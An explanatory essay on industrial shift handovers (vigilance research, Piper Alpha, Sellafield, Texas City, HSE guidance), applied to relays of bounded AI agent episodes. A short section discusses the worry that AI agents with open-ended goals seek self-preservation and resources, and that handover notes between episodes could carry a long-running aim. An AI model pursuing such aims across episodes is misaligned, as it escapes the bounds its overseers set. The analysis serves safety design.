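# Shift handovers and what they predict for relays of bounded AI episodes

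## Why continuous watch is divided into shifts

Hospitals, refineries and air traffic control centres run day and night. Nobody can work that long without a break, so staff divide the day into shifts, bounded periods in which one person or crew is in charge. Each shift ends with a handover (a "handoff" in American medicine), in which the outgoing person or crew transfers information and responsibility to the incoming one. AI developers are now in a similar position, because they give AI systems jobs that outlast any single run.

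These workers divide a continuous watch among themselves. A continuous watch is a duty to keep some condition true, or to notice when it fails, and it is never complete. An operation to remove an appendix ends when the surgeon closes the wound, so a surgeon can deal with a long operation by staying until it is over. Keeping the patient stable afterwards has no such end point. A nurse who has kept the patient safe until six in the morning has done none of the next hour's work, and cannot get ahead by working faster. The nurse also cannot stay until the work is finished, because the ward still needs someone awake after that patient goes home.

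Most real jobs combine continuous watch with tasks that can be finished. For example, an operator watches a plant while a technician replaces a valve. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, as summarised in Human Factors 101's *Communications*, advises completing critical tasks such as maintenance within one shift where possible, so that nobody has to explain a half-done job to the next crew. That advice can't apply to the watch itself, because it has to continue from one shift to the next.

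### Mackworth's clock

The experimental study of watchkeeping grew out of a problem in the Second World War. British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their radar screens for the blips of German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, reports that they missed more and more blips as the watch went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943 and built a laboratory task that imitated the radar's sweep.

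Mackworth's apparatus, as described in Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (2022), was a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface. It moved the same distance every second but occasionally skipped a step, and the observer had to report each skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test* (2011), a computer version of the task, has 12 in 30 minutes, or one movement in 150. Some observers did this for two hours, and others for one hour or for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

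According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, observers' accuracy dropped by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the remaining three half-hours. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during monitoring the vigilance decrement. Shalev reports that observers who took a half-hour break recovered completely, and that performance improved sharply when a telephone message after an hour encouraged observers to try harder. Telling observers in advance that a simulated aircraft would enter a danger zone had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decrement.

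Later experimenters have repeated the basic result many times. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted 37 studies of simple visual signals together and concluded that the loss is small, comes on quickly and is essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Signals that involved movement produced larger losses, which he put down to tired eyes. He also sharply criticized the studies because most gave subjects hardly any practice, few measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the steepest part of the fall.

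Why detection falls is less settled. Since the 1960s psychologists have approached the question through signal detection theory, which separates two things that a plain count of misses runs together. Suppose that every movement of the pointer gives the observer some amount of evidence for a skip, and that real skips give more of it on average than ordinary steps. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread around them:

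d′ = (mean for signals − mean for non-signals) / standard deviation

The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before pressing the button. If sensitivity falls, the observer gets worse at telling skips from steps. If the criterion rises, the observer can still tell them apart as well as before but presses less often, so both correct detections and false alarms fall.

Klein and Feltmate find good evidence that the criterion often rises. One likely reason is that people start a watch expecting more signals than actually arrive, then report less often to match. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity also falls. Two of the first papers to apply the theory reached opposite answers that year. One difficulty is that observers in these tasks make very few false alarms, so when they grow cautious, only their correct detections can fall much, and the calculated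 d′ drops even though their perception is unchanged. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which Thomson and colleagues had people pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. Some of the other words were lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which led people to make more mistakes. An apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared once the experimenters counted only the responses to targets and lures.

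More recent analyses point to lapses, stretches in which the observer is not attending at all. Klein and Feltmate think sensitivity may still decline in some cases, and they expect no single explanation to cover every case. The distinction has some practical importance, because a watcher who has become cautious may need to know how often real signals come, whereas one whose attention has lapsed needs an interruption.

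### The decrement outside the laboratory

Nobody in Mackworth's laboratory could lose a ship by missing a skip. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the Medline database and found only four from real work. Their results do not agree:

| Work observed | Result |
|---|---|
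| Wartime radar | Detection fell after 30 minutes for submarines and 45 minutes for aircraft |
| Radar, simulated data mixed into live air traffic, 16 operators | No decrement |
| Airport baggage, 20-minute spells against up to 60 minutes with optional breaks | No difference in simulated threats caught |
| Norwegian breast screening | 0.2 fewer cancers found per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, and 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 |

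Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then added a much larger study of their own, using records from a trial of 1,069,566 women in the English breast screening programme. Two experts from a pool of 360 had independently examined each woman's mammograms. The proportion of cancers the experts caught did not change over as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which for most of them meant over two hours of work. They also became faster, going from 74 seconds a case to 55, and raised fewer false alarms, with the share of women they recalled for further tests falling from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case. In one arm of the trial, the two experts went through each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so easier cases at the end of the batch cannot explain it.

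This is strong evidence about mammograms but weaker evidence about radar, because a mammogram stays on the display until the expert has decided, while a radar blip can disappear before anyone notices it. The experts also set their own pace and chose their own breaks, so they could stop when they felt tired, before they started making errors. And they had to make a decision on every case, while Mackworth's observers had nothing to report for nearly all of their two hours.

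How busy the watcher is probably affects the decrement, but the findings are mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which observers monitored 6 to 36 separate sources and showed little or no decrement over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with only three displays, the decline began with the first signal. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the low-intensity attention of driving down an empty highway from the high-intensity attention of driving in city traffic at rush hour, and uses "vigilance" only for the first. A night shift in a control room can require both kinds of attention. The decrement seems most consistent when the work is dull, the signals are brief or faint and the watcher cannot set the pace.

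### Thirty minutes and twelve hours

Mackworth's group recommended shifts of no more than 30 minutes for work that demands constant vigilance. Shifts in hospitals and refineries commonly last 8 to 12 hours, so their length is not set by when attention to rare signals begins to slip.

The decrement can explain the pattern of work inside a shift. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite rules that give cervical screeners a break every 10 to 15 minutes and baggage screeners one every 20 to 30. Air traffic controllers also work under limits on continuous time at a position. Even very short pauses can help. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. In a crew, one member can take the screen while another rests or does something more active, and the two can swap half an hour later. Each swap is a small handover, but both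 people have been in the same room all along.

Shift length depends on limits that act over many hours. People have to sleep, and their body clocks make them less alert at night whatever the rota. Klein and Feltmate cite an experiment in which dolphins, which can sleep with half the brain at a time, went on detecting target tones for at least 120 hours without a break. Human watchkeepers need relief long before that, and labour rules limit how long an employer may keep them on duty. Staffing favours longer shifts. A plant that changed crews every 30 minutes would need 48 handovers a day, and people would travel to work for half an hour's duty. With 8-hour shifts it needs three handovers, and with 12-hour shifts two.

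The two time scales interact, since sleep loss makes the decrement worse, but they need separate remedies. A coffee break restores attention to a screen but doesn't make up for a missed night's sleep. A new crew arrives rested but hasn't seen what happened in the last eight hours. Human Factors 101 cites several studies in which accidents cluster around the changeover, with the most at the start of a shift. Longer shifts mean fewer changeovers, but at each one the outgoing crew has more to explain and is more tired. The British guidance therefore advises workplaces on 12-hour shifts to rely more on written communication and to allow more time for the handover.

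### What a handover has to carry

When a day nurse hands over a patient to a night nurse on the evening after an appendix operation, the night nurse needs to know the patient's present state, such as pulse, blood pressure and pain. The night nurse also needs the open items, meaning unfinished work or anything abnormal that the next person must know about, such as a blood test whose result is not back. There may also be a standing restriction, an instruction not to do something, or not without approval, that stays in force until someone lifts it. For example, the patient may not be allowed food until the surgeon has visited. The day nurse also has expectations to pass on, such as that a slight fever is likely overnight but a climbing pulse would be a bad sign. Finally, the two nurses must agree on when responsibility passes, or each may assume that the other is answering the alarm.

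If the handover goes wrong, the night nurse can recover only some of this information. The nurse can take the pulse again, and a missing blood result may turn up when the laboratory calls. A restriction is harder to recover, because a patient who must not eat looks like any other patient, and nothing at the bedside reveals the omission until somebody brings food. Expectations aren't visible either, and without them the night nurse may treat the fever as an emergency or the pulse as routine.

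It is easy to leave something out of a handover by accident. Human Factors 101 lists several obstacles, including that people do not realise they have something to pass on and that listeners hear what they expect to hear. The British guidance therefore asks for handovers to be done face to face, both in speech and in writing, with as much time as they need. It makes both the outgoing and the incoming person responsible for accurate communication. Human Factors 101 also encourages read-back, in which the incoming person restates the key points so that the outgoing person can correct them.

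### Bounded work for AI

One prominent argument for bounding an AI system's work is based on safety, rather than on a need for sleep or a contract of employment. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services instead of a single all-purpose agent. LessWrong's *AI Services* defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler's own example is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text, however much knowledge of the world it needed to do it well.

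Drexler addresses a familiar worry about advanced AI, that an agent with an open-ended goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources because those things help with almost any such goal. He ties these secondary aims to final goals "of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future". A system optimised for a bounded task, especially one with a fixed time horizon, need not have them. Drexler argues that this is true at any level of intelligence, citing Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He allows that high-level agents in some applications may still develop such aims.

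Unlike translation, a continuous watch such as keeping a plant safe has no end date. A developer who gave the whole watch to one AI system would be giving it something close to the kind of goal that worried Drexler. The alternative is to divide the watch into episodes. An episode is one run of an AI agent with a defined start and end. For example, an agent might watch the plant until six o'clock, record its state and stop. A relay is a chain of episodes in which each takes over the work of the one before. Whether a relay is as safe as its short episodes is an open question, because the notes passed between episodes can carry a long-running aim as easily as a list of valve settings.

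Developers also have a more mundane reason to divide long work. The language model inside an agent can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and the agent's instructions, its own messages and the output of its software tools all accumulate there. Before the window fills, developers can end the episode and start another from written notes. Or they can use compaction, which replaces the accumulated history with a shorter summary so that the agent can go on working. Either way, a restriction that drops out of the text no longer guides the model, unless the agent can find it again in a stored file. (Whether attention also deteriorates within a long run is a separate matter, on which the human decrement is no guide by itself.)

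Read-back is harder to reproduce in a relay because an episode that has ended cannot answer its successor's questions, as an outgoing nurse can at the bedside. With compaction, the same model may write the summary and then work from it, leaving nobody to notice an omission. A relay can have a real read-back only if its designers keep the outgoing episode running until the incoming one has restated what it received.

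## Piper Alpha, 1988: a pump restarted without knowledge of its missing valve

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea, more than 100 miles from Aberdeen. Explosions and fire destroyed it on the night of 6 July 1988, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two crew members of a rescue boat. The disaster has become a standard example of a failed handover, because the night shift appears to have restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve.

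Some of this account is inference, because most of the platform ended up on the seabed and important witnesses to the last decisions about the pump had died. The British government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, which sat for 180 days and heard about 260 witnesses. Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, dates the publication of his report to 12 November 1990. Cullen reconstructed the cause on the balance of probabilities, the standard used in civil courts, which means he judged his version more likely than not to be true.

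### Two pumps

Piper Alpha separated gas from the oil it produced. As the gas expanded and cooled, part of it turned into condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane. Two pumps, A and B, pushed the condensate into the oil pipeline to shore, with one running and the other on standby. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, losing both pumps would have forced the platform and two of its neighbours, Tartan and Claymore, to shut down.

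Pumps of this type push out a fixed volume at each stroke, so a blockage downstream can raise the pressure to a dangerous level. Each pump therefore had a pressure safety valve to relieve it, as the Society of Petroleum Engineers' article *Process Safety* describes. Pump A's valve, PSV 504, was on the next floor up, about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres to one side (Macleod and Richardson, *Piper Alpha*, 2018). Nobody standing at the pump could see whether the valve was there.

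Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, summarises what witnesses told the inquiry about the day. He managed the Aberdeen office of the engineering firm that investigated the cause for the Crown, and he wrote before Cullen reported. Maintenance staff shut down pump A on 6 July to work on its vibrating drive coupling, and planned to do its 24-month overhaul at the same time. While the pump was idle, they also recertified PSV 504, the last safety valve on the platform that still needed it. Technicians removed the valve in the early afternoon and finished the recertification, but had no time to refit it before the shift ended.

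The normal practice was to close the open pipe with a blind flange, a round metal plate that bolts over the end. Macleod and Richardson think it almost certain that the technicians fitted one, but nobody tested it for leaks. The lack of a test did not matter as long as pump A stayed empty.

At about 21:45 pump B shut itself off, for reasons that remain unclear. The operators tried and failed to restart it. Condensate was still arriving, and the control room operator acknowledged an alarm that he took to mean the level was rising in the vessel upstream. A production supervisor came into the control room, collected the paperwork for pump A and signed it off so that the pump could return to service. The maintenance supervisor signed a little later. Both had some reason to think the pump was usable. Macleod and Richardson report that the night shift knew pump A was down for maintenance but also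 that nobody had begun work on it.

Gas compressors then began to trip, and gas alarms sounded in Module C, the compression area where PSV 504 was normally installed. Witnesses heard a sustained, high-pitched screech. The explosion followed at about 22:00.

### What the inquiry could and could not establish

Cullen concluded that the most likely cause was a leak from the blind flange at PSV 504 after the operators had let condensate into pump A. A leak of as little as 30 kg over half a minute would have been enough. There is good evidence for the two signatures on the pump's paperwork and for some activity near the pumps just before the explosion. But nobody who saw the gas cloud survived, so the claim that the operators let condensate into pump A is an inference from these facts and the order of the alarms.

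The state of the flange is also an inference. In closing submissions to the inquiry, Occidental's lawyer argued that Terence Sutton, a technician with the contractor Score, had fitted the flange alone and left it loose. Sutton died in the disaster, and the lawyer conceded that there was no direct evidence of how he had done the job. Score's lawyer replied that the truth might never come out.

There were rival explanations. The Crown discounted one, described by Sylvester-Evans, in which liquid entered a gas compressor and broke a cylinder. Another involved hydrates, ice-like solids that form in wet gas. The platform had been running without its gas-drying equipment for three days, and for about four hours that afternoon a leaking pump had roughly halved the supply of methanol, which prevents hydrates. Hydrates might have stopped pump B and then blocked the pipework downstream of its own safety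 valve, so that the valve failed under excess pressure while operators tried to restart the pump. The Crown thought this technically feasible but found that survivors' evidence pointed against it. In another version, the leak was still at PSV 504, but a mixture of condensate and air had ignited inside the pipe and dislodged a flange that Sutton had tightened properly.

A later court case supports Cullen on the physical cause. The Herald's *Hero and colleague take the rap for explosions which left 167 dead* reports that, more than nine years after the accident, Lord Caplan decided a civil action over who should bear the cost of the damages. After 391 days of evidence, he too attributed the accident to a loose flange and the repressurising of pump A. He had not seen Cullen's report, and some of his witnesses had not appeared at the inquiry. Their agreement is therefore some evidence for this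 explanation, although both judges lacked the same wreckage and the testimony of the same men who had died. Neither the inquiry nor the courts identified what ignited the gas. CMS's *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals*, a law firm's summary of the final appeal, lists the source as unknown.

The two judges disagreed about who was at fault. Caplan blamed Sutton and Robert Vernon, the lead production operator, by name. Cullen had severely criticised Occidental and had not named either man as culpable.

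### Every route the news could have taken

The night shift did not know that PSV 504 was off and that pump A therefore must not be run. The missing valve was an open item, and the ban on running the pump was a standing restriction. Piper Alpha had a formal system for this kind of information, the permit to work, which is a written authorisation that states what maintenance is under way, on what equipment and under what isolation.

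The valve job had its own permit. Occidental's procedure required someone from maintenance and someone from operations to meet at the end of the shift, inspect the work site and sign the permit together. *Building Process Safety Culture* (Center for Chemical Process Safety, 2005) summarizes Cullen's findings on what happened instead. The maintenance staff decided not to work overtime to refit the valve. The job's supervisor suspended the permit until the next day and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff the state of the work.

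The permit was the main written record that the valve was missing, and Sylvester-Evans places its return at about the time of the handover. The timing probably explains much of why the operators did not know about the valve, since that was when they had least time to read permits. According to Macleod and Richardson, the operators were busy with their own handovers at that hour, so maintenance supervisors had fallen into the habit of signing permits and leaving them in the control room or the safety office.

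Accounts of the repair differ. According to a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE (2005), the crew fitted no regular blind flange but did speak to the shift about the unfinished repair. According to a summary published the same year by the institute's Center for Chemical Process Safety, the crew fitted a blank loosely and did not tell operations. The summary deserves more weight because it condenses Cullen's report directly.

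The production supervisor found a separate permit, which covered maintenance of the pump itself. Neither permit referred to the other, so he could read the pump permit, correctly conclude that nobody had started the overhaul, and cancel the permit, and he would have been more confident for having checked the paperwork.

He would have needed luck to find the second permit. Staff kept current permits in pigeonholes in the control room and, according to Sylvester-Evans, arranged them by location. The pump was on the 68-foot level and its valve was in Module C, so the permits for the two jobs would have gone into different slots even if both had been current. Suspended permits normally went to the safety office, where staff filed them by trade or contractor. To find the valve permit there, he would have had to know already that a valve contractor had been working on pump A.

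Nobody had written about the valve in the control room log or the maintenance log. Operators often left maintenance out of the log. The handover notes of 5 July recorded that the plant was running well.

The incoming crew could still have learned about the missing valve from the outgoing crew. The two crews discussed the pump, but nobody mentioned the valve, and lead production operators did not go through suspended permits with each other at changeover. Some staff already knew that handovers were poor. One told the inquiry, "It was a surprise when you found out some things which were going on." The incoming maintenance supervisor could also have looked through the permits or walked to the site, but BTW Media, an online publication that paraphrases Cullen's first volume, reports that incoming supervisors made no such checks.

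Read-back would not have helped here, because it only catches errors in what people say. The night shift could have repeated every word about pump A accurately and still not known about PSV 504. To catch an omission, the incoming crew needs an independent list to check the conversation against, and on Piper Alpha the obvious one was the file of suspended permits.

### Would a better handover have stopped the restart?

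A better handover would probably have prevented the restart, if "handover" includes the paperwork. BTW Media reports that Cullen concluded much the same: a competent team would not ordinarily have restarted the pump if others had recorded the missing valve accurately, displayed and cross-referenced its permit, and discussed it. However, only the discussion is a handover in the everyday sense, and the case that it alone would have prevented the restart is weaker.

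One difficulty is that news of the missing valve had to pass from maintenance to the day operators, and then from them to the night operators. The first transfer failed, so the day operators may not have known at changeover that the valve was still off. If so, even an honest and thorough handover could not have included it. The valve technicians, like most people on board, also worked for a different company from the operators. The House of Lords' final appeal judgment, *Caledonia North Sea Ltd v London Bridge Engineering Ltd* (2002), records that contractors employed 134 of the 165 who died on the platform.

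According to The Herald, Cullen found that someone other than Vernon should have assumed at handover that the valve work was incomplete, and should have told the incoming staff. This standard is demanding but sensible, because a day operator who knew that a valve had come off that afternoon, and had heard nothing about its return, had grounds to treat it as missing until someone showed otherwise.

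A spoken warning would also have depended on memory. Pump B failed later in the shift, when the operators were dealing with alarms. If someone had mentioned PSV 504 in passing at changeover, the right person would have had to remember it at 21:50, with a vessel filling up and production on three platforms at stake. A log entry or a permit displayed in the control room would have lasted longer.

Without a shift change that evening, the day operators would still have been on duty when pump B tripped. The maintenance supervisor would still have left the permit without speaking to anyone, but someone in the control room might well have remembered that a valve had been removed earlier and asked about it. Dividing the day into shifts therefore made the accident more likely. The split between maintenance and operations also mattered, and it would have remained without shifts.

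The permit system had been failing for some time before the evening of the disaster. Cullen asked whether the procedure was adequate, followed, monitored and supported by enough training, and Macleod and Richardson report that the answer was no in each case. The Center for Chemical Process Safety mentions missing signatures and gas-test results, and operations staff who often closed or suspended permits without inspecting the site. An accident had killed a contractor's rigger on Piper Alpha in September 1987 and exposed weaknesses in both permits and handovers. Occidental pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death, which permit problems had partly caused, and made no substantial improvement afterwards. *Shift handover*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls the failure to pass on information at handover one of many factors that contributed to the disaster, which seems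 about right.

### What a physical lock would have changed

All the routes described so far depended on somebody writing, reading, saying or remembering something. Physical isolation works differently, because it puts an obstacle between the operator and the mistake. Engineers have several versions:

- A worker can close the valves on either side of the equipment and padlock them.
- A worker can insert a spade, a solid metal plate, into the pipe itself.
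- In double block and bleed, two closed valves stand in series with an open vent between them, so that anything leaking past the first escapes through the vent before it reaches the second.

The Crown concluded that workers had probably isolated pump A electrically and mechanically but had not spaded it. Macleod and Richardson explain that this isolation was easy to reverse. The operators had to restore the electrical power and open the suction and discharge valves, which worked by gas pressure. To open them, they would reconnect the air supply and press toggle buttons on a panel beside the pump. They needed no key and did not have to take any pipework apart.

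A spade on the pump's inlet would very probably have prevented the explosion. Removing it would have meant opening the pipe, which would have taken far longer than the quarter of an hour between pump B's failure and the blast. The job would also have needed a maintenance crew, giving more people a chance to ask about PSV 504.

A padlock is less certain to have prevented the restart, because that depends on whose lock it was. If the pump had carried only a lock for the overhaul, the two supervisors who signed off the overhaul permit would have removed it by the same reasoning. The valve job needed its own lock, with a key that only the valve crew's supervisor could release. A production supervisor who had cleared every obstacle he knew about would then have come across the valve lock and had to find out what it was for.

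Even with good locks, the crews would still have needed to talk at handover. If the night shift had known before the other pump failed that its standby was unavailable, it might have arranged for someone to refit the valve or planned an orderly shutdown. A supervisor who finds an unexplained lock when production is about to stop may also decide that somebody forgot to remove it. And someone has to put the lock on. The spoken handover would still have mattered for running the plant well, but the crew's lives would not have depended on it.

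Workers can padlock a valve, but they can't use a lock to enforce a standing restriction such as "tell the supervisor before changing the flow rate."

### From a leak to the loss of the platform

The first explosion burned something like 30 kg of fuel, or 45 kg in Sylvester-Evans's estimate. Most of the destruction came later, from three gas pipelines that joined Piper Alpha to other installations. Fire weakened them until they burst. Sylvester-Evans lists their contents, and Macleod and Richardson the times:

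| Gas pipeline | Gas it held | Burst at about |
|---|---|---|
| From Tartan | 450 tonnes | 22:20 |
| To MCP-01, a compression platform | 1,280 tonnes | 22:50 |
| To and from Claymore | 260 tonnes | 23:20 |

The fire reached these pipelines partly because the firewalls between the modules were rated to withstand four and a half to six hours of fire, but not an explosion. Occidental had added the gas equipment next to the control room, on a platform built for oil. The first blast broke through the walls on both sides of Module C. On one side it wrecked the control room and cut off power and communications, and on the other, fragments of wall severed a condensate pipe and started an oil fire.

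No water from the platform's own pumps reached the fires. Staff had switched the pumps from automatic to manual because divers were in the sea and the intakes could have sucked them in. Other platforms did this only when divers were working close to the intakes. On Piper Alpha the pumps stayed on manual most of the time, although a 1983 audit had recommended ending the practice. Someone now had to go through smoke and fire to start them. Vernon, whom Caplan would later blame, put on breathing apparatus and tried, but could not reach them. He went on towards the control room to raise the alarm, and nobody saw him again. Even if the pumps had started, the water might have been inadequate, because tests in May had found that about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected module were blocked.

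Meanwhile Tartan and Claymore kept pumping oil, Claymore for about an hour. Their managers knew Piper Alpha was in trouble but not how badly, and they expected someone to tell them if they had to stop. A shutdown valve on Piper Alpha seems not to have closed fully, so some of the oil flowed back into the fire beneath the gas pipelines. Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, whereas nobody could have emptied the gas pipelines in time. According to BTW Media, Cullen was more cautious and thought an earlier stop might have reduced or delayed the escalation but would not necessarily have saved the platform.

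Many of the men gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, as they had been trained to do. Smoke covered the helicopter deck within about a minute. In all, 109 people died of smoke inhalation.

None of these problems had anything to do with shift handovers. The walls and pipelines had been dangerous for years, whoever was on duty. Setting the fire pumps to manual was a long-standing practice that an auditor had already questioned, so it was not information lost between crews. The delay on Tartan and Claymore was a failure of communication between people who were on duty at the same time. The platform also had other leaks, including a small one at a pressure switch on pump B two days earlier, which staff repaired the next day. A perfect handover on 6 July would probably have prevented that evening's explosion, but the platform would still have been unable to survive a later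 one.

### What Cullen recommended

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the British government accepted all of them, according to *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations*. Many concern the escalation and evacuation. Recommendation 34 deals with permits to work. According to a minister's account in Hansard's *Offshore Installations*, Cullen considered a single standard system for the whole industry neither necessary nor practicable, and asked for harmonisation instead. Some consistency clearly made sense with so many contractors offshore, since a fitter might otherwise meet a different system on every platform.

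Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, as Cullen had advised and the Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that month. As BTW Media describes it, the Executive's current permit guidance closely addresses the gaps on Piper Alpha. It calls for staff to cross-reference related permits, display them, pass on relevant information when a job runs across a shift change, and control the return of equipment to service. Separate guidance covers isolation and handover.

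Cullen also wanted companies to design their own systems for managing safety, because he thought people were more likely to make a system work if they regarded it as theirs. He insisted that auditors examine what staff do as well as what the procedure requires. Occidental had assigned its lead safety operator to monitor permits. He reported no problems, and the managers assumed all was well without making an independent check.

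## Sellafield, Texas City and Buncefield: handover guidance and its limits

Five years before Piper Alpha, staff at the Sellafield nuclear site in Cumbria pumped highly radioactive liquid into the sea, and British writers on shift handover have cited the case ever since. After Piper Alpha, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published detailed advice on handovers. That advice had been in print for years when the Texas City refinery in the United States and the Buncefield fuel depot in England exploded in 2005, both after poor handovers.

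### Sellafield, 1983

British Nuclear Fuels reprocessed reactor fuel at Sellafield and sent some of its liquid waste to sea through a pipeline. In November 1983 staff washed out the reprocessing plant during annual maintenance. The next month the Environment Secretary, Patrick Jenkin, told Parliament that a "management error" had put liquids and solid particles of unusually high radioactivity into a sea tank (Hansard, 1983). According to the House of Lords version of the statement, staff tried to transfer the more active material to another storage tank but only partly succeeded. A significant quantity went out to sea.

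The discharges lasted six days. *SIXEP at 40*, a retrospective by the site's current owner, the NDA, describes a slick and contaminated debris on nearby beaches. In February 1984, Jenkin told MPs that the likely harm was at worst skin irritation from prolonged contact with the debris, but he still advised people not to use the beaches unnecessarily (Hansard, 1984).

The handover literature covers the case very briefly. HSE attributes the discharge to "a failure of communication between shifts". Jim Ross, a consultant with a company that sells electronic shift logs, adds in *Shift Handover – Where are we now?* that the failure left staff confused about what one tank contained. Neither account quotes the logs, so we cannot tell from them whether the description of the tank's contents changed as one shift copied it from another. (AI relays run a similar risk whenever an episode rewrites the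 notes it received.) Jenkin declined to discuss the events in detail because the Director of Public Prosecutions was making inquiries.

According to his statement, staff tried to move the active material out of the sea tank, so somebody knew it was there. The published accounts don't establish whether the information was lost before the liquid reached the sea tank or afterwards, when a later shift may have believed that the transfer had solved the problem.

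The remedies were mostly engineering. British Nuclear Fuels installed monitors on the discharge line and automatic cut-offs for the pumps. The local MP, John Cunningham, said the official reports had found no warning systems in that part of the plant, which means that nothing there would have alerted a crew that was wrong about a tank's contents. HSE also recommended revised operating instructions, according to Hansard (1986), and the company was building a third sea tank by then. Jenkin boldly claimed that the new equipment made a repetition impossible. A cut-off that responds to radioactivity does at least work regardless of what the previous shift recorded.

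### What HSE asks for

In its early guidance on handover, HSE did little more than ask managers what arrangements they had for passing information between shifts. Adamson, Lardner and Miller complained in *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* that neither this guidance nor other guidelines explained what to communicate or how. Ronny Lardner, a psychologist, had studied handovers for a master's thesis in 1992, and HSE's 1996 literature review (OTO 96 003) grew out of that work.

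The review divides a changeover into three parts: the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange information, and the incoming staff check what they have heard as they take over. More practical advice followed in 1999 in HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (HSG48), a general guide to human factors with only about a page on shift communication.

Some of the advice has better support than the rest. The table lists HSE's main requests and the grounds that HSE and Adamson et al. give for them.

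| What HSE asks for | Grounds |
|---|---|
| A two-way exchange in which people confirm, clarify and repeat | Experiments with small groups: more feedback made communication more accurate, but slower |
| A face-to-face meeting | Communication theory: each person can correct the other at once |
| Both speech and writing | Communication theory: people need some repetition to understand |
| Extra care after a long absence, or with an inexperienced colleague | Reports from nuclear and process operators that these handovers are harder |
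| Extra care when maintenance spans shifts | Accidents: most of those that HSE links to failed handovers involved planned maintenance |
| A clear choice of key information, with the rest left out | Judgement, which interviews with operators can inform |
| Enough time | Judgement |

Read-back has the best support, although HSE doesn't use the word. The experiments were done outside control rooms, but the mechanism is simple enough that the result probably applies there too. The advice about time is much less precise. Wilkinson and Lardner, in *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield*, say that a handover on 12-hour shifts typically lasts up to 30 minutes, and that less may be enough if the handover is well organised and the plant is simple or running steadily.

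The advice about absence and inexperience also has a theory behind it. Operators run a plant using a mental model, an internal picture of the equipment's state and behaviour. If two operators have similar models, one can brief the other quickly and leave much unsaid. If one has been away for ten days, or the plant is behaving oddly, their models differ and they need to ask and answer questions to bring them into line. HSG48 accordingly warns that misunderstandings are most likely when two people understand the current state of the process differently.

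Adamson and colleagues tried to put the advice into practice at a large British refinery in 1994 and 1995. Most of the existing log books were ruled diaries with no set headings, and operators wrote mainly about what had happened and little about what might happen next. The new logs had compulsory headings for safety, maintenance and technical problems, outstanding work and general remarks, and whoever filled them in had to sign them. Operators helped design a version for each of about 55 posts.

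The results were encouraging, but the evidence was weak. In the pilot area, operators recorded more about maintenance and technical problems than before. About three months after the whole refinery started using the logs, the team interviewed 38 people, of whom 71% thought log-keeping had improved and 66% thought handovers had. These were opinions, collected by the same people who had introduced the change. There was no comparison group, and there were no accident figures.

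The research base is narrow too. Wilkinson and Lardner found little original work since Lardner's unpublished thesis. They trace much of the guidance in aircraft maintenance, spaceflight and patient safety to the same source, so the agreement between these industries is weaker evidence than it looks. They do cite a 2004 study by Patterson and colleagues, who watched handovers in space shuttle operations, nuclear plants and ambulance and rail dispatch and listed 21 strategies, most of them familiar. Lardner founded The Keil Centre, the consultancy that wrote the 1996 review and offers handover audits. Most of the advice is sensible, but it rests more on careful professional judgement than on testing.

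### Texas City, March 2005

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and harmed more than 170. According to Honeywell's *Effective Shift Handover*, the immediate cause was an overflow of liquid from the blowdown stack, a tall vent for emergency releases, while operators were running the raffinate splitter, a distillation tower. The liquid gave off a cloud of flammable vapour, which exploded.

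The start-up of the unit ran across a shift change. Ross summarises the 2007 findings on the changeover by the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents. The night operator, who had done all the work, left early and took no part in the handover, which was brief as a result. The shift log entries were short and ambiguous, and the incoming crew misread them. The night shift also had not recorded which steps of the start-up procedure it had completed.

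Any one of these gaps might have been harmless without the others. A procedure with completed steps ticked off would have shown the day crew how far the start-up had gone, even with nobody there to ask. A conversation with the night operator would probably have cleared up an ambiguous log. HSE asks for handovers to be both spoken and written so that one can make up for the other, but at Texas City both failed at the same changeover.

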